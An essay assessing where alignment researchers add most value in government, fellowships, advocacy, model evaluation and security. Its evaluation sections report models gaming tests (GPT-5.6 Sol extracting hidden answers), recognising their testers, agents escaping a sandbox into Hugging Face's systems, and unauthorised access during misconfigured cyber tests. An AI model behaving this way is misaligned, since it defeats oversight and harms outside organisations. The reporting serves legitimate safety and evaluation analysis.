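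Leung ran OpenAI's governance team before she became chief technology officer of AISI, one of the world's largest government teams of AI researchers. From August 2025 she was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. She gave up both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), which credits her with helping to build the institute's technical research. She came to that work from governance, and although she may have understood the research very well, a generalist who spends years among researchers can do that too.

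None of AISI's directors has come from alignment research. Beaumont took over from Oliver Ilott, the founding director, in 2025. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that Beaumont had held government roles since 2007 and that AISI said he had led an AI research laboratory. He therefore had something like the referred expertise that Collins and Evans describe in managers of scientific projects. De Zoete, who replaced him in August 2026, had less of this expertise. His official biography, *Henry De Zoete*, covers a business that switched households to cheaper energy suppliers, several government posts, and his time as Sunak's AI adviser, when he led the work to set up the institute.

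Burnikell's career is even better evidence that a generalist can learn this work. He joined the civil service through an internship for students from poorer backgrounds and worked on Covid-19, supply chains and housing for Ukrainian refugees. He then became head of safety in the taskforce that preceded AISI. By 2026, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, he was setting the institute's research strategy and leading its technical research and evaluation teams. The biography doesn't show whether he did this well, but AISI promoted him, and that November he and de Zoete signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as its directors.

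In June 2026 AISI advertised for a director and a *Chief Research Officer* to lead it as equals, with the research officer in charge of science and the director in charge of policy, national security and operations. The director needed a strong understanding of AI or "a demonstrable ability to rapidly acquire" technical expertise, which in practice means interactional expertise. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026), which reported the August appointments, mentions no chief research officer. With Irving gone and Leung no longer full-time, the institute had fewer senior people with a background in AI research than at the start of the year.

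Some of the early researchers stayed only briefly. According to the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, the academic David Krueger spent six months helping to set it up. Two of the three research directors it named in early 2024, Irving and the Oxford professor Yarin Gal, had left by November 2026. Short stays help keep an institute's inside knowledge of developers up to date, but someone else has to remember why the institute made its earlier decisions. At AISI, that person has often been a civil servant.

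### What AISI cannot do

AISI has no regulatory power. If it finds a dangerous flaw in a model, it tells the developer, who decides what to do. It also depends on developers for access to their models. Anthropic gave it Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, when no other government body outside the United States could test the model. AISI published its findings within six days of the announcement.

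AISI can't compel developers to cooperate, so technical skill probably matters more there than it would at a regulator. A developer gets little from sending its unreleased model to people who can't find anything wrong with it. Davies says that companies fix what his team finds and report back. But developers may also cooperate because they want good relations with the British state, or because AISI works closely with the intelligence agencies. Outsiders can't easily separate these motives.

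Accounts differ on how much AISI learns in return. The New York Times reported that its researchers are not told how developers train their leading models, while AISI claimed "privileged access to their development approaches". Both could be true if developers discuss their methods in general terms but withhold the details of training. Without those details, AISI's evaluators can't rule out that a model learned in training to recognise a deception test.

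AISI shares much of its research only with selected companies and agencies. Outsiders can count its papers and staff, but they can't tell how often a researcher's findings changed a minister's decision.

### The American institute

The American institute began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In April 2024 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, named Paul Christiano its head of AI safety. Christiano had led alignment work at OpenAI and founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists seven leaders, of whom he was the only alignment researcher.

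One of the others, Rob Reich, introduced himself in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (Reich, 2025) as a political philosopher who had spent seven or eight years mostly among AI researchers in Stanford's engineering buildings. The American institute, like the British one, wanted both researchers and people who could talk to them.

A month before the announcement, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff were threatening to resign over Christiano's expected appointment. They reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future, would compromise the agency's objectivity. One source also complained that he had been rushed through the hiring process.

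The report is thin because it relied on at least two anonymous sources, gave no count of discontented staff and named nobody who had resigned. Raimondo, Christiano and the institute's director had not yet replied when it was published. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, which the atomic scientists founded, told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the tasks the president had set, which included work on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. He also thought fast hiring deserved praise, because the president's deadlines required it. Still, he understood why scientists accustomed to careful measurement were uneasy about evaluating hypothetical risks, and he said it would be a shame if the appointment drove good scientists away.

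Staff reportedly objected to Christiano's associations and to how he got the job, but they were not reported to doubt his knowledge of machine learning. Britain also hired researchers unusually fast, but under rules that a regulator had approved and later publicised. Such rules might have answered the complaint about rushing, though they would not have satisfied anyone who objected to effective altruism.

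In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Britain had renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that February. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, became head of CAISI. He lost the post within days, so his removal can hardly have been a judgement on his work there, though accounts of it differ. Chris Fall, a science administrator, succeeded him but resigned after three months, and Arvind Raman became acting head.

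Fall's short stay makes it harder to blame the turnover on Burns's background. Fall was an experienced administrator with no career at an AI company to defend, and he also left quickly, though he may have had quite different reasons. Two cases show little more than that running CAISI in 2026 was an insecure job for people of either background.

That insecurity still affects the decision to move. In the invented example of the researcher and the generalist, a 50% chance of losing the policy post almost immediately cuts the researcher's expected policy output from 6 units to 3. Unless the researcher could go straight back to their old job, they should then move only if a unit of alignment work is worth less than 0.3 units of policy work, instead of 0.6. Someone who has just sold shares or left a team at a developer often can't return.

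### The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office is both a regulator and a centre of expertise. When the Commission set up the office in 2024, it said the office would employ more than 140 people. That figure includes lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrative assistants as well as technology specialists, so it isn't comparable with AISI's 100 technical staff. One of the office's five original units works on AI safety. The Commission can also consult a scientific panel of independent experts, who advise it while keeping their own jobs.

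The office recruits from a smaller pool than AISI. The Commission normally requires its staff to be EU citizens, and many alignment researchers are British or American.

The EU AI Office has legal powers that AISI lacks. Under the EU's AI Act, it can require a developer to hand over documents on how it trained and tested a model, and it can evaluate the model itself. An alignment researcher in Brussels could ask whether a model had trained on scenarios like those in a deception test, and the developer would have to take the request seriously. The researcher's technical judgement might be more useful there than in London, even with fewer technical colleagues. Much of the remaining work, such as deciding whether an answer satisfies the law and defending that decision in court, is for lawyers.

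### Comparing London and Washington

Hiring researchers was probably only one reason for Britain's success. Britain also spent nearly nine times as much a year on its institute as the United States did, relaxed the hiring rules for it, and gave it a clear job studying the gravest risks. The United States placed similar work in NIST, an agency with long-established practices and a different purpose. The same researchers would probably achieve much less at CAISI, with $10 million a year and a new head every few months.

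Political trust also differed between Britain and the United States. Trendall (2026) reports in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* that de Zoete had been digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign to take Britain out of the EU, and an ally of leading Conservatives. A Labour government still put him in charge of AISI. In Washington, the alleged revolt over Christiano concerned his associations, and Burns was in his post only briefly. British politicians of both main parties seem to have accepted that the institute is useful. Its research may have helped to persuade them, and so may de Zoete and others who know how to talk to politicians.

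Comparing jobs inside the AI Security Institute (AISI) is more informative, because they have much the same pay rules, politics and mandate. AISI could not run its tests without technical staff, so the case for having them in government is strong. Whether it needs alignment researchers in particular depends on the team. Of the seven example research areas AISI lists, alignment and the control of models that may be misaligned both need alignment researchers. Testing safeguards and autonomy is close to what many alignment researchers already do. Work on cyber misuse needs security specialists at least as much as alignment researchers, and research on how AI influences people or how society can withstand its effects needs social scientists.

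The two teams that best suit an alignment researcher are also the ones where moving changes their work least. Someone who joins AISI to do alignment research changes employer and takes a pay cut, but the world loses little alignment work. Someone who leaves the field because they expect default training to be enough would have to join one of the other teams, where they have less of an advantage over an ML engineer or a security specialist. So far, people like Burnikell and de Zoete have directed the institute, dealt with ministers and kept it going through a change of government.

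## Technical people in legislatures, think tanks and advocacy groups

It is much easier to find out where technical people have gone in Washington than what they changed there. A technologist in a senator's office has to persuade people, and if a bill passes, dozens of others will have worked on it too. An evaluator at AISI, by contrast, can find a weakness in a model and see whether the developer fixes it.

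### How the fellowships work

The best-documented way for technical people to move into policy is a fellowship, in which a non-profit pays someone to work in a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank, usually for a year or two. Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist, founded one of the main programmes, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Before that, in 2019, he was hiring staff for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalled that technical people with no policy experience were "really risky" to hire, and that it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He thought this was a loss and set out to make technical applicants less risky to hire. But his experience is also evidence in favour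 of hiring generalists, since even a think tank devoted to technology often preferred to train them.

Horizon chooses fellows through written questions, interviews, references and a short paid work test, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), which reprints the call for 2027. Applicants usually need to show expertise in a technology such as AI or biotechnology, though coursework or deep self-study may be enough. Past fellows include historians and lawyers. From January to March, fellows learn part-time how the federal government works and how to write memos. In April and May they approach possible hosts, with introductions and interview practice from Horizon, and nearly all find a place. A fellow with a PhD or three years' experience earns $130,000 a year, plus $17,000 towards benefits.

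The training is short. In 2022, the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) ran the first round, which gave fellows going to agencies and think tanks about seven hours of training a week for eight weeks, plus a weekend in Washington. An alignment researcher could do this without leaving their job, but would learn most of what policy work involves only after the placement began.

TechCongress, founded in 2015, places fellows only in Congress. Khan, in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*, calls the fellowship "a master's in Congress". Applicants write essays and a policy memo, then go through several rounds of interviews. In its early years, TechCongress looked for people with degrees or experience in science and engineering. As technology policy spread into housing and healthcare, TechCongress also took journalists, economists and geneticists. Khan says congressional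 offices were eager to have them.

Horizon had placed more than 80 fellows by early 2026 and was preparing 35 more, according to *Senior Program Associate*, a job advertisement from the Horizon Institute for Public Service. TechCongress has placed nearly 140. Horizon says that over 90% of its former fellows went on to full-time work in policy or government. Of the 130 people TechCongress had placed by December 2025, 35 (27%) had become full-time congressional staff, according to its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). These percentages aren't comparable, because Horizon's includes jobs in think tanks and agencies. Both programmes also choose people who want careers in policy, some of whom would have got policy jobs without help.

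### How many fellows know machine learning

Few of TechCongress's fellows come from ML, and none of the latest group mentions alignment research. TechCongress' *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* contains 16 biographies, which divide roughly as follows:

| Main background | Fellows |
|---|---|
| ML, data science or AI | 4 |
| Product management, design or consulting | 4 |
| Security or cryptography | 3 |
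| Other software engineering | 2 |
| Defence analysis and operations | 2 |
| Biotechnology | 1 |

The count of four in the top row is generous. Only one of the four explicitly mentions machine learning experience. Two others are data scientists, and the fourth is a doctoral candidate in computer science who specialises in overseeing AI and other technologies. Two of the fellows in product management and consulting have degrees in political science.

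People from ML can move into permanent jobs in Congress. Ilona Bodnar, a data scientist who specialised in ML and had worked at Google, joined as a fellow in 2025, according to TechCongress' *Announcing Our 2025 Fellows*, and took a permanent job there within the year.

Most of Horizon's 2023 fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology. The share with ML training must be smaller, because a background in AI can mean having written about AI policy rather than having trained models. Some fellows are biologists or biosecurity specialists. Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O’Neil (’25) Enters the Policy World* describes one who had just completed a master's degree in biological threats and infectious diseases.

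The think tank IAPS runs its own programme, and its *2026 AI Policy Fellows* include Matteo Bulloni, who is closer to alignment. He has a doctorate in bioengineering, led a computational research team and attended a seminar on aligning superintelligent AI. He describes himself as a technical researcher moving into AI safety and governance, so he is entering both fields at once.

Congressional offices want more fellows than they can get. In 2019 about 100 offices were interested in 30 fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and in 2020 TechCongress's fellows received an average of seven offers each, according to Open Philanthropy. Some of this demand exists because the offices don't pay the fellows' salaries. The number of fellowships is limited, so an alignment researcher who won one would displace the next-best applicant, as in the invented example with a single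 policy post.

Horizon looks for different people for urgent work than for its ordinary fellowship. In 2026 it recruited for AI security posts in the executive branch that would start as soon as possible. In a call printed by Opportunity Desk, it asked for people who could contribute "from day one", with technical or policy experience in anything from ML to China studies. Horizon particularly encouraged former government staff to apply. An alignment researcher with no government experience would be a weaker candidate for those posts than for the fellowship, even if they knew more about AI than every other applicant.

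### The charge that Horizon spread one funder's views

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* argued that Open Philanthropy was using Horizon to focus Washington on the long-term risk that AI might threaten human survival. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. The three senators leading work on AI legislation under the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for companies that build advanced AI.

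Critics told Politico that licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic, which had financial and personal ties to Open Philanthropy, and would distract Congress from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the arrangement a conflict of interest.

Zwetsloot replied that Horizon does not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon also refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to influence specific policies. A spokesman for Open Philanthropy said it had no active role in choosing, training or placing the fellows.

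The reply about screening is only partly convincing. In 2021 Open Philanthropy asked for people who were interested in, or knew about, the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology on society. A document it updated in August 2022 said the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also said the programme valued ideological diversity. A fellowship that advertises for people interested in a danger will attract many who are worried about it, even if nobody asks them what they believe.

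The charge of secrecy is weaker. Fortune (2023) described Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence", but Politico had found many of the fellows' placements and previous employers on Horizon's website.

There is also little evidence that the fellows moved policy towards the funder's views. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow had worked on licensing. A fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee worked mostly on a law about semiconductors and research, and the fellow in Senator Todd Young's office had little to do with AI.

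The *Washington Examiner*'s later article, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, made a similar complaint about export controls. Senator Jim Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow before he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best AI chips. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. The newspaper counted nine Horizon fellows placed with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. Some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic views of AI, which suggests that they do not all promote one funder's opinion.

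Two of the main critics in Politico's reporting, Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, are AI and computer science researchers. They objected to Open Philanthropy's priorities, and more technical knowledge on either side would not have ended that disagreement. An alignment researcher in a Senate office would be more open to the same accusation than most fellows, because alignment research exists largely to deal with the danger in question. TechCongress partly protects its fellows by placing equal numbers with each party and by taking no more than 20% of its budget from any one funder, a limit stated in one of its job advertisements.

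### MIRI changes course

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment research groups, shifted its whole organisation towards policy. It had changed direction before. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of AI smarter than people, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He decided he was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment in about 2003. In 2017 it started a research programme that involved more engineering. Nate Soares, one of its leaders, said in 2020 that the programme had "largely failed".

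In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that policy and communications would probably take priority over research from then on. MIRI's leaders thought it very unlikely that anyone would solve alignment in time to prevent human extinction. They had also found that politicians and the public took warnings about AI more seriously than they had expected. For example, Schumer had opened a Senate forum by asking each guest how likely AI was to end in catastrophe. Bourgon still thought policy was very unlikely to work, but more likely than any other plan he knew of.

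So MIRI moved because it considered alignment too hard, while Garriga-Alonso left the field for the opposite reason. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) states that MIRI aims to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Someone who expects default training to be enough for alignment would have no reason to help with that.

One staff member dissented in a note to Bourgon's announcement, arguing that research was MIRI's "greater comparative advantage" in the medium to long term. The dissenter wanted MIRI to do technical work that would help regulators, such as research on safety standards, and to address its arguments to government science advisers and decision-makers at AI developers. A reader asked whether people MIRI had recruited for their technical knowledge could do work that required quite different skills.

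MIRI dealt with that problem partly by hiring. Stewart announced in its newsletter that he had joined its growing communications team and that MIRI was recruiting researchers for a new technical AI governance team. He had previously taught mathematics and programming and worked at another research group. MIRI's change of course is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that alignment researchers can learn policy.

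The governance team has since written about how countries could verify an agreement to limit AI development, and about what model evaluations can and cannot establish. This is close to what the dissenter had asked for. A technical background helps most with this kind of work, though for verification the relevant background is mainly in hardware or cryptography.

Soares himself went from helping to lead MIRI's research to answering questions from worried members of Congress. He thinks he gave up little, because he no longer had much hope in the research. No government has agreed to the shutdown MIRI wants, but MIRI expected that, so its failure so far is a poor measure of how persuasive its staff are.

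### The Frontier Security Institute

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit that does research and advocacy, chose people from government when it expanded in Washington. In June 2026 it set up the Frontier Security Institute to explain advanced AI to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress, and to explain their needs to AI developers. *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) names four of the institute's leaders.

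Isaac Harris, the executive director, spent 23 years in the US Navy and commanded a destroyer. He then advised the defence secretary on China and technology security and worked for a House committee on China. Jeremy Pelter, the chief operating officer, had been acting secretary of commerce. Aaron Frank, the research director, is a computational social scientist who used to work at the think tank RAND. The head of communications came from the Red Cross. None of the four is an ML researcher.

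CAIS also announced a technical appointment that day, but at CAIS itself rather than the new institute. Its new president, Devin Kim, had built tools and infrastructure for training xAI's Grok models. CAIS seems to have decided that it could supply technical knowledge from San Francisco, while the Washington office needed people whom officers and officials already trusted. This shows what one employer wanted, but it is too early to say whether the arrangement works. A retired naval officer will need help with two of the institute's first subjects, how to secure AI models and how military users test them.

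### Three careers

Venkatasubramanian, one of Politico's critics, is a computer science professor at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in 2022. The blueprint created no legal duties, and it is hard to say what it changed.

Katherine Jin came to policy from biotechnology, where she co-founded a company whose products protect patients and healthcare workers from infection. She then became a technical adviser to a New York state senator and, according to her TechCongress biography, led revisions of the New York Privacy Act and of AI legislation. In January 2026 she joined the office of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Her knowledge of infection control can't have helped much with a privacy bill, so she presumably relied on skills a good generalist might also have.

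Jeff Alstott, an information scientist at RAND who had worked in the Biden White House, had the most mixed results. In April 2023 he circulated a detailed proposal to license advanced AI, which he said he had already shared with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet, which made his advocacy harder to defend than if it had been open. RAND said he made the request because the document was unfinished. Politico reported the request that October, along with a $5.5 million grant that Open Philanthropy had given RAND in April for research on AI risk.

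Alstott did get senators' attention. After he and others testified about existential risks that September, Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". But Congress did not pass a licensing law, and three years later Ro Khanna was still only proposing that the government certify new models.

### Comparable generalists

RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, argued for licensing in the same year, before a House committee and in the *Washington Post*. He had spent much of his career running organisations and government offices. He founded CSET and later oversaw technology and national security policy in the White House, where Alstott worked with him. If Congress had passed a licensing law, nobody could have separated the effects of Alstott's technical knowledge, Matheny's contacts and OpenAI's own lobbying for licences.

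Matheny also told RAND staff in October 2023 that their analyses had informed new export controls and an executive action due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner. President Biden signed an order on AI at the end of that month, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Any influence RAND's experts had on the order therefore lasted less than 15 months, and better analysis is unlikely to have prevented a new president from revoking it.

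The founders of the fellowships may have had more lasting influence than any single fellow. Zwetsloot is a political scientist, and the founder of TechCongress had been a congressional staff member. Together they have placed more than 200 people in policy jobs. In 2021 the TechCongress founder told a House committee that two senators had used a defence bill to create another technology fellowship modelled on his (TechCongress, *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress*). This documented effect on a law came from knowing how Congress finds and keeps its staff.

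Fellows also affect laws, but these effects are hard to confirm. In New America's *22*, the founder of TechCongress credits the 22 fellows he placed after the start of the Covid-19 pandemic with writing the technology provisions of the relief packages and getting a bill on emergency medical supplies signed into law. A fellow may well have written those provisions, but a legislator had to want them first. Fellows often choose to work for legislators who already care about their subject, so a good bill from an office with a fellow may owe more to the legislator than to the fellow.

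Congressional offices rarely say which staff members wrote what. A software developer joined Lori Trahan's office as a TechCongress fellow in January 2026, six months before the FRONTIER Act. His biography lists privacy, scams and competition among his interests. Outsiders can't tell whether he worked on the bill, let alone whether an ML researcher or a lawyer would have improved it.

If about 100 offices want 30 fellows, researchers could compare the technology bills of offices that got a fellow with those of offices that wanted one but didn't get one. They could also compare fellows with and without ML training. Without such comparisons, the placements are evidence that Congress and think tanks welcome technical people, but not that ML researchers have more influence there than lawyers, political scientists or former officials.

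## Model evaluation and computer security

Tests of AI models are much better documented than work in Congress, and several tests went badly wrong in public in 2026. It is fairly clear which experts could have prevented those failures and which could explain them afterwards.

### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network. The evaluator starts with a threat model, a description of who might cause the harm, how they would do it and what the AI would contribute. Writing one takes knowledge of the danger. AISI points out that government evaluators can draw on national security expertise, and The New York Times describes AISI's staff as a mix of weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers. ML researchers are the natural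 experts on only a few threats, mainly the possibility that AI will automate AI research.

One task in AISI's April 2026 test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was to take over a cyber range, a simulated network for the model to attack. A full takeover required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Building a range requires people who know how real networks work and how attackers get into them. AISI built a harder one later that year with SpecterOps, an American security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

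The evaluator then tries to get the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. This means switching off safeguards, supplying tools, improving the prompts and allowing enough computing time. AISI found that raising the usual limits on computing changed both the measured ability of models and how fast the best ones seemed to be improving. Elicitation needs ML research skill more than any other step, because the evaluator has to distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that has the wrong tools or prompts. Alignment researchers have a further advantage if the model may be underperforming on purpose, because some of them study this behaviour. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting it.

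Scoring a cyber range is comparatively simple. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. No model had completed the range before, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. But with only ten attempts, three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, by a standard calculation. Written answers are harder to score, so evaluators often have another model grade them and then have to check its grading. A statistician with little background in AI could do much of this work.

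The last step is to interpret the results. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that they set only a lower bound on a model's ability, because failing a task doesn't prove that the model can't do it. It is also unclear how far success in one setting carries over to another. The April range was a small, weakly defended network, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The test therefore showed that Mythos Preview could sometimes take over such a network, which is worrying but is little evidence of how it would fare against a well-defended bank.

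METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how an evaluator gets from a measurement to a conclusion about risk. METR considered two threats, that AI might automate AI research and that a model might copy itself and operate outside anyone's control. It had already concluded that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to make either threat real. It then estimated the new model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350. That was in line with the trend, so METR judged the new model a low-risk improvement. Estimating the time horizon takes statistics, but deciding that an improvement is small enough to be safe takes judgement about how models develop.

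AISI was able to publish its results on Mythos Preview within six days of the announcement partly because it had already built its ranges and tried seven models on two of them. An institute that hired excellent researchers in the week of the announcement would still have needed months to build the test.

The April result was out of date by December 2026, when AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into the harder range, Zero Energy, in every completed run. AISI had not deliberately left them a way in. The range took five months to design, build and secure, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. There were no human defenders, and a mistake in the network's configuration gave the models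 a better starting position than AISI had intended, so the result doesn't show that they could break into any well-protected company. But AISI needs a harder range, and it will need security specialists to design it.

### When the model cheats

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is the best case for hiring alignment researchers as evaluators. METR gave the model over 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The model often cheated, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely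 on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. If METR counts cheating as failure, it will underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly but cheated because that was quicker. If it counts cheating as success, it credits the model with work it didn't do. If it excludes attempts that involved cheating, it loses all its data on several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a very capable model.

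A statistician can calculate all three figures and their uncertainty, but can't tell which is most accurate without knowing why the model cheated. It may have been unable to do the task, learned in training that shortcuts earn high scores, or interpreted the instructions as allowing them. METR believes the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. An evaluator could test this by changing the wording and rerunning the tasks, much as alignment researchers do when they look for the cause of a bad behaviour.

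METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead used other test results from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. This approach was reasonable, but it relied on the developer's own numbers and would fail for a model that was far ahead of the trend.

AISI has had a similar difficulty to METR's. In July 2026 it reported models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. That April it had described an experiment in which an agent in a sealed test environment worked out AISI's name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed some of the institute's recent research. A model that can learn this much about its testers may also change its behaviour to suit them.

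Evaluators don't need an alignment researcher for every kind of cheating. If a model can read the hidden answers, a software engineer can move them. Alignment researchers outside the developers are also limited by their access. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI noticed, since OpenAI would then probably notice worse behaviour too. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to hide its misbehaviour. METR says an ordinary test before release can't rule this out, because that takes deep access to the developer's internal systems. OpenAI also had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions based on confidential information, though METR says OpenAI's review did not change them.

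When models cheat and recognise tests, alignment researchers become more useful as evaluators. But this behaviour is also evidence that default training is not enough, which raises the value of the research they would give up by leaving alignment. If default training does prove to be enough, models should cheat less, and evaluators will need less help from alignment researchers.

### What it takes to protect a model's weights

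Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND define five security levels by the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop. A developer at level 1 can stop amateurs, and one at level 2 can stop most professional criminals looking for easy targets. Level 3 is meant to stop organised criminal groups and dishonest insiders. Level 4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable state agencies, and level 5 should withstand most of those agencies' top-priority operations.

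RAND recommends measures such as keeping all copies of the model weights on a few closely controlled machines, cutting the number of people with access, watching for dishonest staff and paying outsiders to attack the system. Banks and defence contractors protect their own secrets in much the same way. A network engineer or an investigator who vets staff could start on most of this work without knowing how a language model learns.

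METR's own security incidents in 2026 were just as ordinary. METR (2026) disclosed in August that thieves had stolen a key in March and used it to run public AI models at METR's expense. In May attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally exposed. METR treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. The NCSC's advice to British organisations after the December test included taking systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, fixing flaws within hours, protecting administrators' accounts and keeping tested backups. Peter Haigh, the centre's deputy chief technology officer, acknowledged that only the urgency of this advice was new.

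ML knowledge matters in a few parts of computer security. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, so its weights take up a terabyte. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold them to 10 gigabytes a day, a thief needs 100 days to copy them. But a thief can often compress the weights to half their size with little loss of ability, so the developer should plan for 50 days. A thief can also copy the model without its weights by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. An ML engineer can estimate how many answers that would take and describe what a suspicious pattern of requests would look like. A security team could learn what it needs about both compression and distillation from an ML engineer in a few meetings.

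The case for alignment researchers is stronger in one newer part of security. Developers now let AI agents work on their own code and computers, which makes the agents potential insider threats. Developers therefore need monitoring that detects when an agent exceeds its instructions or conceals what it has done. Designing this monitoring is part of AI control, the study of how to use a model safely when it may be misaligned. An AISI team attacks leading developers' internal monitors to find their weaknesses. Conventional security engineers know how to watch for human intruders but have less experience judging whether a model's stated reason for an action is the real one.

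### The Hugging Face attack and the misconfigured tests

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. Containing the agents was a security problem. Nobody can fix an unknown flaw in advance, but security engineers plan for such flaws by adding further barriers and monitoring outgoing traffic.

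Explaining the attack took an evaluator's skills. OpenAI said the agents had retrieved the test's answers from Hugging Face, according to The Indian Express. METR investigated the agents' behaviour independently and concluded in August that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the agents' reason for breaking in. Security investigators can reconstruct what an intruder did, but working out what these agents were after meant reading what hundreds of them wrote to one another, a kind of reading METR's staff do all the time.

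Another group of incidents came from a much simpler fault in the test setup. In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error gave them real access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). OpenAI had a similar case with Irregular, a company that builds such tests, in which a model attacked a real website that happened to share its name with an invented target. Irregular said that its customers' disclosures all came from one underlying problem in one scenario. A technician who checked whether the test machines could reach the internet would have found the fault, and knowing ML would not have helped.

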